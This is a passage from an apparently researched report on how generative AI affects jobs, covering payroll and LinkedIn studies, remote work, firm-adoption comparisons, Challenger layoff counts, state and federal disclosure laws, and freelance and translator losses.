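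Benefit claims are also a poor measure of hiring, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues instead used more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later were less likely than earlier graduates to enter jobs highly exposed to AI, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. The later graduates also entered fewer well-paid jobs of every kind, which suggests a broad slump in graduate hiring.

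The decline's early start is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT began it, but AI could have added to it later. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the fall among young workers was not notable until 2024, when models were much better and more firms used them. Frank and colleagues object that unemployment risk should then have kept rising through 2025, and it did not. But their risk measure covers people of all ages who lost jobs, while the payroll gap concerns 22–25-year-olds whom firms did not hire, so unemployment claims could be stable even as that gap widened.

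### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose that remote work could reduce hiring mainly for beginners. Managers find it harder to supervise and train people they rarely see, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced recruits. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the paper.

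When they considered AI exposure alone, occupations with exposure two standard deviations higher had a junior share of hiring about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. Considering only exposure to remote work gave much the same result. When they included both in the model, the remote-work estimate held up, while the AI estimate shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to tell apart because occupations' exposure to the two has a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and cleaners are near the bottom. Including two explanations with correlation c in the same regression multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1 ÷ (1 − c²). At 0.77 this is about 2.5, so the standard errors grow by more than half. The estimate for the more accurately measured explanation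 also tends to include part of the other's effect. Remote-work scores come from what employers offered, while AI scores come from judgements about what a model could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result.

They also compared firms with a similar mix of occupations and found that those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023–25. This comparison doesn't rely on the occupation scores, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. The comparison may therefore not separate the effect of remote work from that of AI.

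Brynjolfsson and colleagues got different results from payroll data. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure cut the team's estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points (see the table of controls). Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, which include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. When the team applied Lambert and Schindler's method to ADP's payroll records as closely as it could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and a commercial firm's coding of which jobs are junior, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and workers' ages.

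The result for tellers and receptionists is the most informative. Remote work cannot have made them harder to train, which suggests that it is not the whole explanation, though it could be a large part of it. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work split junior jobs into separate routine tasks that software could then take over. If he is right, dividing the decline between remote work and AI makes little sense, because AI could not have had the same effect without the earlier change. Lambert and Schindler limit their conclusion to the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025, and do not rule out large effects of AI elsewhere.

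### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Exposure scores cannot show which employers use AI, so a second group of studies identifies the firms or workplaces that have adopted it and compares them with others.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) tracks 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms through their online résumés. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that placed no such advertisements, while senior employment hardly changed. Junior employment fell because hiring slowed, as in ADP's records.

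Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no such losses in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours.

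This is strong evidence that chatbots had not displaced many Danish workers who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about beginners. A survey of employees leaves out people who were never hired, and workplace totals can hide losses in a small group. If 7% of a workplace's staff were in their early twenties and their number fell by a fifth, total employment would fall by only 1.4%, which is within the 2% margin.

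Studies of firms' accounts and spending are more positive. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that European firms that adopted AI became 4% more productive without cutting jobs. Kharazian and colleagues linked payments that 21,559 American firms made through Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to online career profiles. They counted a firm as having adopted AI from the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI suppliers at least $100.

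SIEPR summarises the result as 10% employment growth in the two years after adoption, but only the third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee saw this growth. Employment at those firms was 10.2% higher than at similar heavy spenders that had not yet adopted, and entry-level employment was 12.0% higher. Employment at the other two-thirds was 0.6% lower, which could be chance.

The heavy spenders have 27 employees on average, against 193 at the other adopters. Based on these averages, the 1,664 heavy spenders had about 44,000 staff in total and the 3,969 lighter spenders about 768,000. The growth was therefore at firms with about 5% of the adopters' workers, and it amounts to about 4,500 jobs. The confidence interval for the lighter spenders runs from a fall of 3.7% to a rise of 2.6%. If that range applied to firms of every size, the lighter spenders could have lost as many as 28,000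 jobs or gained as many as 20,000. The study is evidence against large job cuts at firms that buy AI, but it leaves open whether those firms added or cut jobs overall.

### Why adopters differ from other firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot study AI adoption themselves because ADP hides its clients' names. They list four difficulties with studies of adoption that Chandar and Klein Teeselink raised in a 2026 paper. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may act before they adopt, and one firm's adoption affects others.

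Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which can bias comparisons between adopters and other firms in either direction. In the year before adoption, the median adopter in the Ramp data grew by 6.0%, while the median firm that never adopted grew by 1.6%. Venture capitalists had invested in 34% of adopters and 9.5% of the others. Comparing the two groups would make AI appear to cause growth that was already under way. AI can also appear to cause job losses when a struggling firm buys it to save money, since the firm would have cut jobs anyway. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, adds that worker shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI.

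Kharazian and colleagues reduce this bias by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later. This works well for the lighter spenders, whose employment moved in line with the comparison group's in each of the 11 months they tested before adoption. For the heavy spenders, total employment differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months, when chance alone would usually produce one or none. Timing may also matter, since a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and begin recruiting in the same month. The estimated employment gain for heavy spenders reaches about 32% after 18 months, which seems too large to attribute to tools that initially cost them an average of $34 per employee a month. Their AI spending also includes computing power and access to models, which some probably use to build products for sale.

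Poor measurement of which firms use AI tends to make its effects look smaller. In late 2025, survey estimates of the share of American firms using AI ranged from under 20% to 78%, depending on who was asked and how, so many firms classified as non-adopters probably use it. If AI cuts employment by 10% at every firm that uses it, and 40% of the firms classified as non-adopters use it, employment in that group falls by 4%. A comparison of the two groups would then show an effect of 6% instead of 10%.

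Firms may also stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work soon. If so, the months before adoption would already include part of AI's effect. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this. After researchers showed employers evidence of what AI could do, the employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans to match.

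### Losses at competing firms

Even a perfect comparison between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't would miss jobs that adopters take from their rivals. Suppose two translation agencies have 100 translators each, and one adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins clients from the other.

| | Translators before | Translators after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that adopts AI | 100 | 110 | +10% |
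| Agency that does not | 100 | 75 | −25% |
| Both agencies | 200 | 185 | −7.5% |

A researcher who uses the second agency as the counterfactual would conclude that AI raised employment by 35 points, even though 15 translators' jobs have gone and the agency that lost them never used AI. Adding more firms to the comparison does not solve the problem if many of them compete with firms that use AI. The comparison can also miss gains, for example when cheaper translation lets a client of the first agency expand abroad and hire sales staff.

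Some people who lose work to AI were never employees of the firms that adopted it. Kharazian and colleagues describe an earlier study of Ramp's records, in which Stevens found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelance work. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. Freelancers are not part of a firm's headcount, so a study of adopters' employees would miss these losses.

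Researchers could include rivals and freelancers by comparing whole industries or regions, where one firm's gain and another's loss enter the same total. But industries that adopt AI quickly also differ from slower adopters in their sensitivity to interest rates, use of remote work and staff education, so the comparison again depends on the assumption of parallel trends.

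## Do employers' statements show how many jobs AI has cut?

Payroll data and household surveys do not record why a job ended, so researchers infer AI's role by comparing groups of workers or firms. Employers know what they decided, and many give a reason when they announce layoffs. The most quoted American figure for jobs lost to AI is a count of the announced cuts that employers attributed to it.

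### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago firm that companies pay to help laid-off employees find other work. Each month it publishes a count of job cuts announced by US-based employers, sorted by industry, state and reason. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges and republishes the figures for traders, says that the count relies on states' data about mass layoffs and does not separate imminent layoffs from later ones. The count also includes some people who accept early retirement.

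In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), the job cuts listed under each reason for 2025 add up exactly to the year's total, so each cut is counted under only one reason.

| Reason | Cuts announced in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cost-cutting drive (DOGE) | 293,753 | 24.3% |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 15.9% |
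| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| No reason given | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| Technological update, possibly AI | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| Loss of a contract | 16,797 | 1.4% |
| All other reasons | 139,162 | 11.5% |
| Total | 1,206,374 | 100% |

The July edition of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) describes two cases that were hard to compare. Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its jobs in an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted all the cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that misleading. Challenger put these cuts under "possibly AI", the category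 for companies that blame new technology and only allude to AI. The nursing cuts may be the clearer case of displacement, but the AI figure excludes them because the hospital did not attribute them to AI.

In November 2026 employers cited AI for 20,992 job cuts, or 28% of the 75,321 they announced, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November they cited it for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Employers have cited AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, when the firm Challenger began tracking it as a reason. That total matches the sum of the 2026 cuts and the 71,825 that Challenger's January report gave up to the end of 2025.

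The monthly figures vary widely. April's comes from CME Group, and May's, the highest on record, comes from the May edition of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). The AI figures for June and for August and September are differences between running totals.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
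| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The swings in announced cuts, including the 97% fall between May and October, come mostly from when large companies choose to announce their plans, not from changes in AI's ability to do office work. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced that by 2030 it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply, partly because of AI. Challenger counted 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, so the company's plan probably accounts for most of the sector's total. If the plan covers 15,000 jobs and the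 company spreads the cuts evenly until the end of 2030, it will cut about 300 jobs a month. The Ohio figure may also be a poor guide to local losses, because Challenger lists cuts under either the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on what the announcement states.

### Against the official count of layoffs

The official measure is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which the BLS asks a sample of employers each month how many workers they hired and how many left. It counts workers who quit separately from those the employer laid off or dismissed. In a typical month of 2025, it recorded roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals and a little over 5 million separations of all kinds.

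By comparison, employers announced an average of 63,000 cuts a month in the first 11 months of 2026, and cited AI for about 13,000 of them. The cuts Challenger counts equal about 4% of a normal month's layoffs, and those citing AI less than 1%. Challenger's count misses most layoffs because small firms make them, or because large firms let a few people go at a time without announcing it. The official figure also includes dismissals for poor work and the end of seasonal jobs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

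The 21% is therefore AI's share of announced cuts, and there is no good reason to apply it to layoffs in general. If AI caused 21% of all layoffs, employers would be laying off about 360,000 people a month because of it. The separation rate in exposed occupations would then probably be rising in the payroll records, and it is not. The official survey can't supply the right share either, because it doesn't record why employers laid people off or what work those people did.

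### Why the count can be too high

Companies sometimes drop or shrink the job cuts they announce. The reasons they give for the cuts are a larger problem. "Naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors", says Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, although it also puts off employees and recruits. He thinks the appeal to investors is why companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

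An announcement that mentions AI can cover layoffs made for different reasons. Suppose a software company lays off 100 people. AI now does the work of 20 of them, the company hired 50 during the pandemic for products that never sold, and it is cutting the other 30 to pay for computing power. If the company says only that it is reorganising around AI, Challenger will count 100 AI job cuts, even though AI has displaced only 20 people. The 30 people cut to pay for computing power also lost their jobs because of AI, but the company may still need the work they did.

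Both of the other motives seem common. SIEPR attributes some of the layoffs to companies freeing up cash for AI investment and some to the reversal of pandemic hiring. It cites press reports in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accuses technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "silver bullet excuse" for overstaffed firms. Both men have money in AI and don't want the public to blame it for job losses, so their claims are weak evidence. Andy Challenger, who has less reason to play down AI's role, said in April that AI was taking the money for the roles whether or not it was replacing the jobs. He has also linked technology layoffs to a decade of over-hiring.

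The totals are consistent with companies attributing to AI some cuts they would previously have called "restructuring". Outside government, announced cuts fell from about 863,000 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 669,000 in the same months of 2026, while cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000. In technology, the industry that cites AI most, total cuts rose by only about 25,000. But the same pattern would appear if other causes of layoffs had eased while AI's effect grew, so the totals can't show whether companies relabelled cuts.

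Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labour data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. She is right about the national data, but a company can replace a few hundred claims clerks with AI without noticeably changing those figures.

### Why the count can be too low

Employers' statements can miss jobs that disappear when companies stop replacing people who leave, because there is no layoff to announce. Human resources executives quoted by SIEPR say that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, which agrees with the payroll and census records. The omission could be large. Crane and Soto roughly estimated from the 2025 payroll study that 475,000 jobs were missing among young workers, while Challenger had attributed 71,825 cuts to AI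 from 2023 through the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a good measure of displacement, but the missing jobs would barely appear in a count of layoffs even if AI accounted for all of them.

Employers can also cut jobs because of AI without saying so. In 2025 they gave no reason for 21,918 cuts, and Challenger classed another 20,219 as possibly AI. Counting all of these as AI cuts would raise the year's AI figure from 54,836 to 96,973. The broad categories of restructuring and cost-cutting could include more. If AI was behind a tenth of the cuts in those categories, that would add another 21,500.

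Some of the jobs lost to AI are at a different employer from the one that adopts it. Challenger observes that companies under pressure usually cut vendors and outside services before their own staff. If an insurer replaces an outsourced call centre with a chatbot, the insurer announces no layoffs, and the call centre company blames its layoffs on a lost contract. Employers attributed 40,758 cuts to lost contracts in the first seven months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Much of the rise may be unrelated to AI, since transport companies also announced far more cuts than the year before, but the category doesn't show how many of the lost contracts went to software.

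### New York's checkbox

American law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and governments can use these notices to ask for the reason. They are known as WARN notices, after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, and several states have their own versions. In March 2025 New York's labour department added a question to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box has to name the technology.

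A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices in New York and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review (2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), published on 3 December, also reports that no New York notice has cited AI.

Chance is a poor explanation for why none of the 160 companies ticked the box. If one in fifty of them had cut jobs because of technology and admitted it, the probability of seeing no ticks would be about 4%. Challenger listed 109,030 cuts under New York in 2025, and at the national rate employers would have cited AI for about 5,000 of them. The box also covers all automation, including ordinary machinery and software. It is hard to believe that none of the companies had automated any of the work they were cutting, so the lack of ticks is better evidence of how employers fill in the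 form than of AI's effect on jobs.

Investors may reward an employer for mentioning AI in an announcement, whereas ticking the box informs a regulator and could help a union or a dismissed worker in a dispute. The nurses' new contract at Montefiore, for instance, would oblige the hospital to meet union leaders if it replaced staff with AI. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb puts more weight on the form itself. He told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

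### Disclosure laws and bills

Other states have gone further than New York. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 requires employers that file WARN notices to state whether the layoffs are connected with AI or other technological change, Giella reports. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must list the job functions that the technology will take over, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish quarterly summaries. Employers who fail to give notice risk a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. The law does not change the existing penalties, 60-day notice period or size thresholds, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Giella reports that it starts in July 2027, but KQED's *California Will Soon Require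 Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives 1 January.

Earlier versions of California's SB 951 required a separate notice when an employer stopped hiring for a kind of work because of AI. Lawmakers removed that provision, which would have covered the larger gap in the data. The final law only requires the state to report on AI's effects on hiring by 2028. An employer can therefore shrink its workforce in an occupation by not replacing people who leave, without notifying the state.

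New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affected their workforce. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they would have to state how many workers AI displaced, how many hours it cut or added, how many jobs it created and how many posts they chose not to refill because of it. The labour department would publish the results by sector, region and size of business. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

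The federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Major companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The department would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, retraining and hiring linked to AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless both pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

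The argument for requiring employers to disclose AI job cuts is that nobody else has the information. Senator Mark Warner says that "good policy starts with good data" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) makes the same point about layoffs, hiring freezes and the permanent loss of occupations. Mandatory reports would also cover firms that never issue a press release. The cost to the state is modest, with the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimating $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year for an earlier, broader version of the bill.

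The main objection to disclosure rules is that employers' answers may be worthless, as New York's have been so far. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026), a policy brief on six federal bills including the Clarity Act, treats the bills' effectiveness as an open question. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape, so disclosure rules could also damage the voluntary data. Even honest employers would find it hard to report how many jobs AI eliminated, because they would need to know how many people they would have employed without it, a counterfactual that economists also struggle to estimate.

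Asking employers for facts avoids part of this problem. A company can list the tasks it has moved to software and the jobs it has left unfilled since, and officials can compare the list with its payroll. California's rule on job functions partly takes this approach, but it applies only after the employer has conceded that automation was a substantial cause.

### What employers tell surveys

Employers answering a confidential survey don't have to impress investors or worry about regulators. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses, according to SIEPR. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, 80% said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

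These answers are compatible with Challenger's count. The 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 amount to less than one in every thousand payroll jobs. If a few dozen large companies made most of them, nearly every other firm could truthfully report no effect.

The number of jobs can fall even when as many firms add jobs as cut them. If 25 firms with 10 employees each add one person, and 25 firms with 500 employees each cut 5% of their staff, together they add 25 jobs and cut 625.

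| | Firms | Employees per firm | Change per firm | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting gains | 25 | 10 | +1 | +25 |
| Firms reporting losses | 25 | 500 | −25 | −625 |

In this example, as many firms gained jobs as lost them, even though 600 jobs have gone overall. The firm sizes are invented, but spending records from Ramp suggest that the pattern is possible, because the AI adopters whose employment grew were much smaller on average than the rest. Large firms could instead gain jobs while small ones lose them, and the count of firms would still be even.

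Executives can also answer accurately and still leave out losses. A firm that has stopped recruiting trainees but hired more engineers will report no change in headcount. A translation agency that lost its clients to a cheaper, automated rival may report that AI has had no effect on its staffing, if it thinks the question is about its own use of AI.

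## Which losses fall outside the job counts?

Executives who answer surveys about AI and staffing leave out people they never employed. When a company stops buying articles from a freelance writer, its headcount stays the same. If she has other clients, she still counts as employed, so no American job count changes even if she has lost half her income. The counts also miss cuts in freelancers' rates and losses among people abroad who work for American clients.

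### When a freelancer's work halves

A self-employed American translator with an unincorporated business might normally work 40 paid hours a week at $40 an hour.

| Her situation | Paid hours a week | Weekly income | Payroll survey | Household survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 40 | $1,600 | Not counted | Employed, full time |
| Clients halve their orders | 20 | $800 | Not counted | Employed, part time |
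| Clients halve their rates instead | 40 | $800 | Not counted | Employed, full time |
| One small job left | 1 | $40 | Not counted | Employed, part time |
| No work, looking for a job | 0 | $0 | Not counted | Unemployed |

The payroll survey leaves her out. The household survey counts anyone who did any paid work during the week as employed, so she could lose 97.5% of her income without being counted as unemployed. Even in a week with no paid work, she may count as employed if she spends it writing to possible clients for her own business.

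A freelance translator's lost hours can show up only in the count of involuntary part-timers, and only if she wants full-time work, meaning at least 35 hours a week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4.8 million involuntary part-timers in October 2026. If 200,000 freelancers each lost half of a 40-hour week, the lost work would equal 100,000 full-time jobs. Unemployment would not change, and the count of involuntary part-timers would rise by about 4%. Because that count mixes translators with shop assistants on short shifts, the cause could not be identified from the increase.

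Even the survey doesn't capture a cut in rates. If a self-employed worker's clients halve her rates and she keeps working the same hours, the survey still counts her as a full-time worker. The Bureau's pay figures for her occupation don't capture the cut either, because they exclude the self-employed.

### Online marketplaces after ChatGPT

Freelance marketplaces keep records that governments don't. On sites such as Upwork, clients post small jobs and freelancers bid for them, so demand can change within weeks. Ordinary employment contracts are more rigid and bundle many tasks together, which is why the early effects of AI might not appear in conventional statistics, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*

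Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold writing, editing and proofreading with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others. Designers and illustrators had similar losses, 2.1% and 5.2%, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Because similar losses followed releases at different dates, they are less likely to be a coincidence.

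The average freelancer earned only about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% cut is about $10. But these percentages probably understate the loss. Hui and colleagues also found that writers were about a tenth less likely to start any job in a given month, and that those who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these results imply about 14% fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86), rather than 2%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the statistical model uses a variant of the logarithm that accepts zeros. Most freelancers start no job in most months, and with so many zeros the model's results no longer convert reliably to percentages.

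Freelancers with better records and higher past earnings lost no less than the others, and may have lost more. The study covers only Upwork profiles that were still active in April 2023, so it leaves out people who had closed their accounts, and it can't show whether anyone made up the lost income elsewhere.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) measured clients' demand directly, using 1.2 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen by 21% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Posts for writing alone fell by 30%. After the image generators appeared, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to the same comparison group. A post isn't the same as a job, since as few as a quarter of posts on this platform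 led to a hire.

The comparison group is a weak point. Demirci and colleagues class data entry, audio and video work as "manual-intensive", but software can do a lot of data entry. In their data, average weekly posts fell by about a fifth for data entry after ChatGPT's release and by less than a tenth for video work. If AI caused part of the fall in data entry, their 21% estimate is too low.

Both studies end in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, reports that a later study by Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, with short jobs declining most. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports from the same research that in fields such as machine learning, where AI makes skilled people more useful, experienced freelancers gained work while novices lost it. The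 payroll records show a similar pattern, with the youngest workers bearing most of the losses.

The newest evidence, from November 2026, comes from staff of OpenAI and Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients ask freelancers to do. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. The next table uses the paper's shares to show what happened over the following year.

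| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Customer service and technical support | 6.5% | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
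| Data entry and transcription | 0.4% | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |

The first two rows and the video row fit a pattern in which clients use ChatGPT for some work and keep paying people for the rest. Customer service and data entry don't fit it. Customer service gained share although people often use ChatGPT for it, while data entry lost share although they rarely do, perhaps because other software now does that work. Chin and colleagues found that 43 of 63 kinds of work fitted the pattern over the longer period from 2023 to 2025. About half would have fitted by chance, so the pattern is real but has many exceptions.

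All of these are shares of a total that shrank between 2023 and 2025, so a kind of work could gain share while clients posted fewer jobs for it. Posts that ask for AI skills or tools have fixed budgets about 52% higher than comparable posts, but we can't tell from the posts whether the people who win these better-paid jobs are the ones who used to write product descriptions. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that AI and freelancers can prosper together. Chin and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim to measure substitution.

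### Clients that moved their spending to AI

Stevens studied the clients instead, using firms' payments through Ramp. As noted earlier, he found that firms dependent on freelancers spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. Among firms that paid sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, the sites' share of all spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

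The share of the firms' spending that went to freelance sites fell more sharply than the spending on those sites. That spending began to shrink only around the third quarter of 2024, so for much of the period the share fell because the firms' other spending grew faster.

The sample is also biased towards showing a decline, because it includes only firms that were buying freelance work in the first half of 2022. Some of them would have stopped even without AI, and firms that started later are left out. More than half of the firms that paid the sites in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. Judging how much AI contributed would require the same figure for an earlier three-year period.

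To get around this, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on the sites with firms that had relied on them less. Over three years the heaviest users cut the sites' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users did. But the heaviest users had spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so part of the cut may have been a return to normal.

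Three cents is also the low end of the estimates. Among firms with the next-highest reliance on freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending came with 30 cents of extra AI spending, though that result was significant only in the last quarter. Neither figure includes spending on AI from Google or Microsoft, or on the engineers who set it up. A firm that cuts $100,000 of freelance work and spends $3,000 to $30,000 more on AI can use the rest to hire staff, lower its prices or raise its profits, but the freelancers lose $100,000 in every case.

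Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives plausible reasons why freelancers would lose work before employees do. A client can let a freelancer's contract lapse without owing severance pay, and most freelance work is a defined task that needs little knowledge of the firm.

### Translators

Translators have faced capable software for longer than most office workers, and many are self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 jobs in 2025, 28% of them held by self-employed people. Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, reported 78,300 jobs for 2023, 32% of them held by self-employed people. These figures imply that self-employed jobs fell from about 25,000 to about 21,000, while other jobs stayed at about 53,000.

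| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 53,200 | 53,200 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 | −4,400 |
| Total | 78,300 | 73,900 | −4,400 |

The whole loss appears to have fallen on the self-employed, as one would expect if clients cut contract work first, but the evidence is thin. The Bureau takes its figures for the self-employed from the household survey, in which each respondent represents about 3,500 people. The survey therefore includes only six or seven self-employed interpreters and translators a month, and a fall of 4,400 corresponds to little more than one respondent.

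The count also combines people who translate documents with people who interpret speech. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 51,560 employees, including 10,270 in primary and secondary schools and 4,520 in general hospitals. Most of the school and hospital employees probably interpret for parents and patients, or in sign language, and the Bureau expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow. If publishers cut translators while hospitals hired the same number of interpreters, the total would not change.

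In 2016 the occupation had 68,200 jobs, and the Bureau expected 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator's *US predicts strong job growth*. A straight line between those figures gives about 76,700 jobs in 2023 and 79,100 in 2025. The actual number was 1,600 above the line in 2023 and 5,200 below it in 2025. The Bureau now expects 75,400 jobs in 2035, fewer than in 2023. The comparison is rough because the Bureau's methods change between editions of its forecast, but the occupation was keeping pace with the 2016 forecast until 2023.

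Job counts leave out jobs that were never created, such as those lost when machine translation slowed the growth of translator employment. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, of Oxford University, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. To check that the software was the cause, they used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a place's use of Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same effect where there should be none.

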